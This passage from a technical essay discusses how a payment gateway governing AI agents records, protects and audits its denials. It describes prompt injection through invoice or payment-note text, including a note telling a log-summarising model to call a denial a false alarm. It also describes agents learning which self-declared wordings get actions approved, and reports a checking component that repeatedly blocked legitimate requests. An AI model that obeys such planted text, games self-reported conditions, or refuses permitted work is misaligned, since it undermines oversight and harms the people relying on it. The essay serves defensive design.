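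The company that provides the model may also hold a record, because buyer-7's payment request appears in the model's output and the denial normally comes back to the model as input. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched their ledger byte for byte. The provider is unusually independent because it has no part in the payment control. But if buyer-7 stops immediately after the denial, the provider never receives the denial message. The model's output also doesn't prove that the request reached the gateway, and the provider has no record of requests sent by a program that doesn't use a model.

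A network proxy in front of the gateway can record both requests and replies without relying on the requester's own log, provided it is the only route to the gateway. Dai and colleagues confined 84 of their runs to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. If a proxy counted 1,000 requests to the gateway and the gateway recorded 999 attempts, the company would know that a record was missing, unless the gateway had merged an automatic retry with the original request. The proxy also has to decrypt the traffic to record more than the number of connections. If the same administrator runs both, comparing their records will catch faults but not a dishonest administrator.

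When the company compares two records, each real event should match only one entry. Dai and colleagues asked a model that knew their rules to add false entries that the comparison would miss. All 35 entries that repeated a genuine sentence went undetected because the software checked only whether the text had occurred. After a one-line change limited each event to one match, the software caught all 50 attempts in the next round. Without this restriction, a company could copy one real denial a hundred times to exaggerate how often its control denies actions.

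These comparisons add several fields to buyer-7's record:

| Field | Buyer-7's denial |
|---|---|
| Attempt | Identifier of the attempt, recorded at 10:05:02 |
| Outcome | Denied; no other outcome for this attempt |
| Position | Entry 500, with the hash of entry 499 |
| Receipt | From a transparency service outside the company |
| Second record | The proxy's entry with the same correlation identifier |

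The receipt arrives after the gateway has signed the record, so the company has to store it alongside.

### Test requests with known answers

A company can also test the control with requests that it ought to deny. Sabey (2026), in *Refusal Transparency*, specifies a "refusal digest", a signed document about one run of such tests. This individual draft is for systems that govern agents, and it describes the following procedure:

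1. For each attack in a published list, the operator sets up a fresh, isolated copy of the system.
2. The operator attempts the attack and notes whether the system blocked it, with the exact error message.
3. The digest lists the events that would have entered the system's log if the attack had succeeded.
4. The operator attaches the complete event log of the attempt and signs the digest.

A verifier checks the signatures and hashes, then confirms that the log of each blocked attack contains none of the listed events. If an attack gets through, the digest records it as an "unexpected pass" and can still be valid, so a reader who wants to know whether the system blocked every attack has to check the totals as well as the signature.

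Each digest contains a 32-byte seed to stop an operator from reusing an old run. The identifiers in the test are derived from the seed by a fixed calculation, so yesterday's event log won't match today's seed. But the operator chooses the seed, and could apparently produce 30 digests in one afternoon and publish one a day. Registering each digest with a transparency service would prove that it existed by a certain date, not that the run was recent. A simple remedy would be to let an auditor choose the seed on the day of the test.

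Sabey states that the issuer attests its own run. The digest also doesn't show which build the operator tested or anything about the time between runs. Sabey plans to have independent operators run the tests and add their signatures, but the current version doesn't include this.

A more basic problem for denial records is that the systems Sabey has in mind block a forbidden step before writing anything, so the only evidence of the block is that the step is missing from the event log. A gateway that blocked every attack but recorded no denials could still get a perfect digest.

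To test the logging, an auditor would have to send the live gateway requests that should be denied and look for a denial record of each one. If the gateway loses 1% of its denial records at random, the auditor has a 63% chance of finding at least one loss with 100 test requests and a 95% chance with 300. These figures do not apply to deliberate deletion, because someone who can recognise the test requests will leave their records alone. The test requests should therefore look like ordinary ones, and the auditor should keep the list of them secret until it is compared with the log. Any test payment should be addressed to an account the company owns, in case the control fails to block it. Afterwards, the company should label the test denials so that they do not distort its statistics or lower an agent's trust score.

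### A crash before the record is written

The gateway can crash after the decision point returns deny but before the record reaches the disk. If the gateway logs only outcomes, the denial is lost. If it has already stored the attempt, the log contains an attempt without an outcome, which the gateway can search for when it restarts.

The restarted gateway should use the correlation identifier to check whether the decision point has its own entry for the request. If that entry shows a denial, the gateway can add the denial to its record and mark it as recovered. If there is no entry, the gateway should record an error with the verdict unknown. Asking the decision point again would not establish the original verdict, because someone may have approved S in the meantime. Before recording either result, the gateway has to wait until the original outcome can no longer arrive, or the attempt could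 end up with two outcomes.

A system can make an allowed action depend on its record, as CATP does. But a denied payment stays blocked whether or not the gateway records the denial, so the gateway can only withhold its reply. If it replies to buyer-7 only after storing the denial record, a crash that prevents the record from being stored also leaves buyer-7 without an answer. Buyer-7's software will probably try again, giving the gateway another chance to record a denial, and buyer-7's log will show an unanswered request.

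With Open Policy Agent's default upload delay, a server that fails permanently could lose several minutes of denial records. The company could send a record of each attempt to another machine immediately and upload the outcomes later in batches. After a failure, the company would at least know how many outcomes were missing and which requests they belonged to.

A full disk is worse, since the gateway can't even record the attempt. If it then blocks every request as a precaution, none of those denials are recorded. The company should reserve some disk space for a running count of denials, or have the proxy keep one.

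### Floods of denials

An attacker can fill the disk by sending requests that the gateway is sure to deny, and a faulty agent stuck in a loop can do the same by accident. If each denial takes up 4 kilobytes, including the record of the attempt, a million denials take up 4 gigabytes. Finding one important denial among them would also be hard, which may be the attacker's purpose.

Past a certain limit, the gateway has to count denials instead of keeping a full entry for each. One summary entry could give the requester, operation, recipient and rule, the number of denials, and the times of the first and last. The number of attempts can still equal the sum of denials, completions and errors. For example, if a flood added 500,000 denials to 1,000 other attempts, the 501,000 attempts would equal the sum of 30 full denial records, 500,000 counted denials, 960 completions and 10 errors.

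How denials are grouped in a summary determines what an investigator can still learn from them. Summarizing half a million requests to pay S the same amount loses little, but if the recipients varied, the summary should list each one. An attacker who knows this might name a new recipient in every request to make the summaries unmanageably large. The gateway then needs a hard limit on how much each requester can add to the log, so that one agent can't crowd out the records of the others.

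Beyond that limit, keeping a random sample of full records is better than keeping the first thousand, because an attacker could send a thousand harmless requests before the one that matters. But a sample of one in a thousand would almost certainly miss any particular request, so the gateway should also keep the full record of every denial that differs from the rest, such as one that cites a different rule.

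The gateway could hash every denial into a Merkle tree, register only the tree head and the number of denials, and delete most of the full records. Kamimura's draft allows batched registration when timing isn't critical. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 1,048,576 denials would take up 32 megabytes, compared with 4 gigabytes for the full records. A deleted record can't be recovered from its hash, but if the gateway builds the tree from its signed replies, each requester may still have its own copy and could then use 20 hashes to prove that its denial was part of the batch.

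The log should also show when the gateway switched to counting, when it switched back, and which limit caused the change. Otherwise, someone who later sees only a few full entries for that hour might conclude that little happened.

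## Who should see which part of the record

A complete log collects a lot of sensitive information in one place. Buyer-7's record alone contains Dana's name, supplier S's account, the day's spending and the limits in the payment policy. Few people need all of this, and some could misuse it.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, observe that one trace rarely serves every audience. A full trace may expose private data, while a summary may omit the evidence someone needs to challenge the decision. They recommend a separate view for each role, with every view tied to the same action identifier and source record. For buyer-7's denial, the correlation identifier could link these views:

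| Reader | What the reader wants to know | What the view contains |
|---|---|---|
| Requester (buyer-7) | Whether to stop, correct the request or ask a person | The denial, a reason code, the correlation identifier, and whether a person can review the decision |
| The requester's user (Dana) | How to get the invoice paid | S's missing approval, the daily cap, and whom to ask |
| Operator | Whether the control worked and what to fix | Both failed rules, the values compared, versions and errors |
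| Auditor | Whether the record is genuine and the decision followed the policy | The whole record, with signatures and the policy file |
| Affected person (the owner of S) | Why the money hasn't arrived and how to object | The stopped payment, the company responsible and a contact; nothing about other spending |
| Automated detector | Whether denials form a pattern | Codes, times, the requester's key identifier and a pseudonym for the recipient; no free text |

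Operators need more detail than anyone except auditors. Xu et al. attribute many of the security mistakes administrators make after a denial to trial and error and a lack of adequate feedback.

The people affected by an agent's actions seem to get the least attention. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only one clearly showed a way to contest an action. The sample isn't representative, and a system may have a complaints process that its documents don't mention. Still, a supplier with an unpaid invoice can't challenge a denial without knowing about it. The company might reasonably delay telling the supplier if it suspects fraud, but it should record who decided on the delay and when it ends.

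A denial record can also contain the information that the control was protecting. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the study behind a control called FORGE, describes a multi-agent personal assistant. A manager's agent asks whether Alex is free for a meeting. The agent that holds Alex's private messages drafts an answer that mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress over a failed client pitch. FORGE blocks the draft and tells the drafting agent to give only days and times, so the manager learns only when Alex is free. If the manager could read the record of the blocked draft, those private details would still be exposed. FORGE's designers keep this traffic in a log that the agents can't read.

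### Detailed and brief replies

The reply to buyer-7 is the hardest view to design because the gateway can't tell whether the agent is honest, mistaken or following an attacker's instructions. Telling the agent that S is not an approved payee lets an honest agent ask for approval instead of repeating the request, but it also shows a hostile one which condition to get around.

*Know Why Your Access Was Denied* (Kapadia and Sampemane, 2004) addresses this conflict with a framework called Know, which uses ordered binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a graph of yes-or-no conditions in a fixed order, and every path through it ends in allow or deny. For buyer-7's payment, the first condition would be whether the company has approved S, and the second whether the day's total stays within the cap. Only the path with a yes at both conditions would end in allow.

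Know combines the diagrams with cost functions to tell users how to obtain access. It also applies a meta-policy, which sets what this feedback may reveal about the access policy. The company could use one to let the reply mention the payee list but not the cap. When a meta-policy withholds a reason, the reply should state that other conditions may apply.

### What FORGE's agents already knew

FORGE returns structured feedback after a denial, and in the customer service simulations its agents still completed the task in about 80% of the trials that included a denial. But the agents also had the full written policy, which was hundreds of lines long in each simulation. A denial without feedback might have been enough to make them consult it again.

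The study also compares the same tasks with and without FORGE. On airline tasks where FORGE denied at least one call, average success was 38.6% without it and 69.7% with it. On the equivalent retail tasks, success was 74.0% without it and 82.3% with it. On tasks without denials, success barely differed. Some of the improvement may have come from stopping a wrong booking or refund before it spoiled the result, whatever the reply contained. The experiment did not compare detailed replies with brief ones.

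A smaller experiment gives better support for detailed replies. Agents answered medical questions using a US government database of drug labels, and they were supposed to register for approval before querying it. Without FORGE, they made 40 unapproved queries over 15 trials. With FORGE, 40 such queries were blocked, and each reply included an instruction to call the registration tool. The agents then registered and reached the right answer in all 15 trials. Since agents had typically skipped registration, the instruction probably helped, though again nobody tested a denial without it.

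The same reply included an instruction to keep calling the registration tool if the first attempt failed. An operator who writes such an instruction should warn whoever runs the detector, because an agent that follows it would produce a burst of failed calls that looks like an attack.

### Sato's reply and log entry

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual IETF draft, specifies a reply and a separate log entry for each policy denial. Under the draft, an agent declares its goal, reasoning and confidence before each action, and the control stores that declaration before evaluating the request.

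| Content | Reply to the agent | Log entry for the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Denial code and written reason | Yes | Yes |
| Number of earlier denials | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's declaration | Full copy | Reference to a stored copy |
| Actions the agent may take instead | Yes | No |
| Steps that would make the action possible | Optional | No |
| State of the affected object | No | Yes |
| Determining rule and policy version | No | No |

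Sato wants the reply to guide the agent's next step, mainly to avoid retries that waste computing, though the draft gives no figures for the waste. Sato also says the written reason must not reveal anything that would help someone get around the policy. A similar restriction applies to the reason in the log, where it makes less sense. The log entry has no other field for the rule, so an investigator gets no better explanation than the agent did. A separate log field for the rules that determined the denial, which the agent never receives, would fix this.

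The control counts earlier denials from its own log and must ignore any count the agent supplies. Sato considers this count safe to reveal because it shows nothing about the policy. In one of the draft's example rules, three earlier denials of the same action lead to another denial and a review by a person, who receives the history of attempts. But the count covers one type of action in one session, so denied payments to three different suppliers would count together, and an agent that opened a new session would start again from zero.

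### Which conditions are safe to reveal

The danger of revealing a condition depends on how the requester could meet it. In another FORGE example, a coding agent tries to publish code that nobody has scanned for security flaws. FORGE blocks the attempt and names the missing scan. The agent runs the scan, finds a flaw that would let attackers tamper with database queries, and fixes it. Naming the condition does no harm here because the agent can meet it only with a passing scan of the latest edits.

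Some of Sato's example rules depend on what the agent claims about itself. One permits a payment only if the agent declares that it is following an explicit instruction. Another requires a self-reported confidence of at least 0.8 to close a booking, and the control doesn't verify that value. If a reply revealed either condition, the agent would learn what to write next time. Sato also envisages a library that shows agents which changes in their declared reasoning led to permission after a given denial code. For rules like these, the library would show agents which wordings get an action permitted.

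Telling buyer-7 that an approval is missing is fairly safe, provided that only a manager can approve S and that the manager checks the supplier independently. Revealing the exact cap is riskier, because an agent can change the amount or split the payment without anyone's help. The reply could include a notice that a spending limit applies and a correlation identifier, which Dana could use to see the figures after logging in. This also keeps the figures from a model that may be following instructions from an invoice.

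Withholding the reason for a denial only slows an attacker down. Anyone who can send many requests can learn something about the policy by comparing those that succeed with those that fail, so the operator also needs to limit repeated attempts and watch for them across sessions.

### Secrets and personal data in the arguments

The record must include the recipient and the amount, but a detector or an outside log may need only a way to recognise them. A plain hash hides them poorly. Suppose someone has the hash of buyer-7's payment and a list of 5,000 possible suppliers. Counting in cents, there are a million possible amounts up to 10,000 euros, so there are 5 billion combinations. A computer that calculates 10 million hashes a second would try them all in under nine minutes.

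A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key:

```
pseudonym = HMAC(key, recipient)
```

HMAC is a standard method for combining a key with a hash function. A recipient always gets the same pseudonym under the same key, so a detector can count repeated attempts to pay S without knowing who S is. Only someone with the key can test guesses about who a pseudonym refers to, so the company should keep the key away from both the detector and the log. A reader might still recognise the company's largest supplier by how often its pseudonym appears. Changing the key every few months limits this, but it also hides attacks that continue across the change.

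Passwords and access tokens need stricter treatment because copies of a log spread to backups and other systems. Buyer-7 might put a token in a payment's note field by mistake, or because an attacker asked it to. The gateway should remove the token before writing the record and leave a marker with the type of secret and, where possible, an identifier that lets the company revoke it. Without this marker, an investigator might not notice that someone had tried to send a credential out.

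Automatic filters will miss some sensitive text, so the company should restrict access to the agent's written goal and reasoning even after filtering them. Sato bans personal data from both fields and recommends checking them for names, email addresses and phone numbers, but acknowledges that such checks can't guarantee that no personal data remains.

Redaction creates a further problem because it changes the record, so the gateway's signature no longer matches. The gateway can avoid this by hashing each field separately with a salt, a long random value, and signing the hashes:

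```
c1 = H(salt1 | "recipient" | "S")
c2 = H(salt2 | "amount" | "4,800 euros")
c3 = H(salt3 | "failed rules" | "2, 5")
signature = Sign(c1, c2, c3)
```

To show the owner of S only the recipient, the company provides that value, salt1, all three hashes and the signature. The owner recomputes c1 and checks the signature without seeing the amount or the rules. The owner can't work out the amount by guessing as long as salt2 stays secret. The owner can also see that two fields are hidden, so the company can't present the partial record as complete.

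### Deletion from a log that nobody can edit

A person may have a right to have personal data deleted, but deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. Sato acknowledges this conflict and names cryptographic erasure as part of the answer, leaving the details to whoever builds the control. The usual method works like this:

1. The gateway encrypts the personal fields of a record with a random key and stores the key outside the log.
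2. The log holds the encrypted fields, and its hashes and signatures cover them in that form.
3. To delete the data, the company destroys every copy of the key.

The log's bytes don't change, so the hash chain still verifies. The time, rule numbers and policy version can stay readable, so the company can still count its denials. But nobody can replay the decision if the deleted fields included values the policy needs.

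This method fails if a backup holds a copy of the key, or if the debugging log or the model's provider holds the same data unencrypted. A plain hash of the canonical request in the record would also let someone confirm a guess about the supplier and amount after the key is gone. The company should use a keyed hash instead and destroy that hash's key along with the encryption key. It should ask its lawyers whether destroying a key counts as deletion in law.

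The company also has to choose how much each key covers. A single key for all of Dana's records makes it easy to delete everything about her, but the company can't then keep one record for a fraud case while deleting the rest. A key for each record solves this but leaves far more keys to manage. Someone who caused a suspicious denial has a motive to delete the evidence, so it makes sense to require a second person to approve each deletion and to log it as a new entry.

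The requester should not control who can read the record or how long it is kept. In Sato's format, the agent's declaration has optional fields for setting a retention period and for hiding the declaration from ordinary auditors. Sato intends operators to control the hiding field, and external auditors with special access could still read a hidden declaration. But a compromised agent could apparently fill in both fields itself, and the draft sets a maximum retention period but no minimum. The gateway should overwrite both fields with the company's own settings.

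### Text from the requester

Buyer-7's record may include a declared purpose, a payment note and part of an invoice. An attacker could have written any of them. Logging the text doesn't make it more trustworthy, because the gateway's signature shows only that the gateway recorded it.

Such text can mislead people and software. A line break in a payment note could make one entry look like two in a plain text log, and the second could appear to show that a manager had approved S. A log viewer that treats the note as web content might run code hidden in it. A language model that summarises the day's denials might follow an instruction in the note, such as a request to describe the denial as a false alarm.

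The gateway should store this text in a structured format that escapes line breaks and other control characters, and log viewers should display it as plain text with its source. Length limits also help, but Sato's limits of 500 characters for an agent's goal and 1,000 for its reasoning still leave plenty of room for a persuasive argument. Under Sato's draft, the person who reviews repeated denials receives the agent's declarations with the case. The review screen should therefore show the observed facts first and mark the declarations as the agent's own claims.

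No label will reliably stop a model from following instructions in the text it reads. A model that reads the log should therefore not be able to approve suppliers, change policies or close investigations. For counts and alerts, the company can use ordinary software that reads only the structured fields. If a model writes a summary, each claim should link to the original entry so that a person can check it.

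### Lowering trust after a denial

Black wants denials to lower an agent's trust score automatically, which would restrict a compromised agent faster than a person could. Microsoft's *Advanced trust and behavior* describes a toolkit with a monitor that can already quarantine agents after denials.

*AgentCap* (2026) gives exact formulas for one such system. Each agent has a score between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.8 by default. Denials count as anomalies, and so do completed calls that the surrounding software marks as abnormal.

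```
after a normal outcome:  new score = score + 0.01 × (1 − score)
after an anomaly:        new score = score × (1 − 0.3)
```

Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its write authority after the second and goes into a sandbox, an isolated environment, after the third. Recovery is much slower, since an agent needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8 after a single denial. If buyer-7 requested a payment to S three times before anyone had approved the supplier, it would go into the sandbox because of missing paperwork.

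Losing some authority can also cause an agent to lose more. After the second anomaly, the control denies any further attempt to write, and that denial counts as the third anomaly. *AgentCap* reports tests of 23 settings, in which it took between 1 and 10 anomalies to sandbox the agent and one legitimate request per trial stayed authorised. These tests show that an operator can make the system more or less strict. They don't show how the system treats an honest agent that makes mistakes or meets a faulty rule.

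Honest agents can collect denials quickly. FORGE blocked 40 queries in the 15 medical trials, and every trial ended with the right answer. If a score like *AgentCap*'s had carried over between sessions, it could have locked some of the agents out before they finished.

Sometimes the control itself is at fault. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a customer service simulation in which a checking component blocked a legitimate change to an order five times. From the second denial on, its stated reason was that the conversation did not confirm the order's status, although the full result from the order system included it. In another run, the agent gave up after the component blocked legitimate requests three times, twice because it found no proof of the customer's identity. The customer had authenticated, but the summary sent to the component omitted this. These two selected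 cases don't show how common the problem is, but in both, an automatic penalty would have punished the agent for the control's mistake.

An attacker could also use the penalty against an honest agent. Ignoring denials under unverified names stops the simplest attack, sending bad requests in buyer-7's name. It doesn't help if a malicious invoice causes buyer-7 to request forbidden payments, because buyer-7's software signs those requests with its real key. A few such invoices could shut down the company's purchasing.

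The restriction is still useful in that case, since an agent that follows instructions from invoices shouldn't make payments unsupervised. But the company should treat it as a precaution, not a finding that the agent is malicious. Holding buyer-7's payments for human approval would contain the risk while its other work continued. Under Sato's draft, an agent that reaches the limit on repeated denials has its whole session paused until a person decides what to do. This stops more legitimate work but has no lasting effect on the agent.

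If the company uses a score, it should count repeated attempts at the same task only once and leave out denials caused by errors or by the low score itself. It should also check whether many agents have started breaking the same rule at the same time, which would suggest a faulty policy update. A restriction should expire unless a person renews it. When a review finds that a denial was wrong, the company should add a correction to the log and recalculate the score without that denial. If buyer-7 had only the one denial, its score would return to 0.8 at once instead of after 79 more actions.
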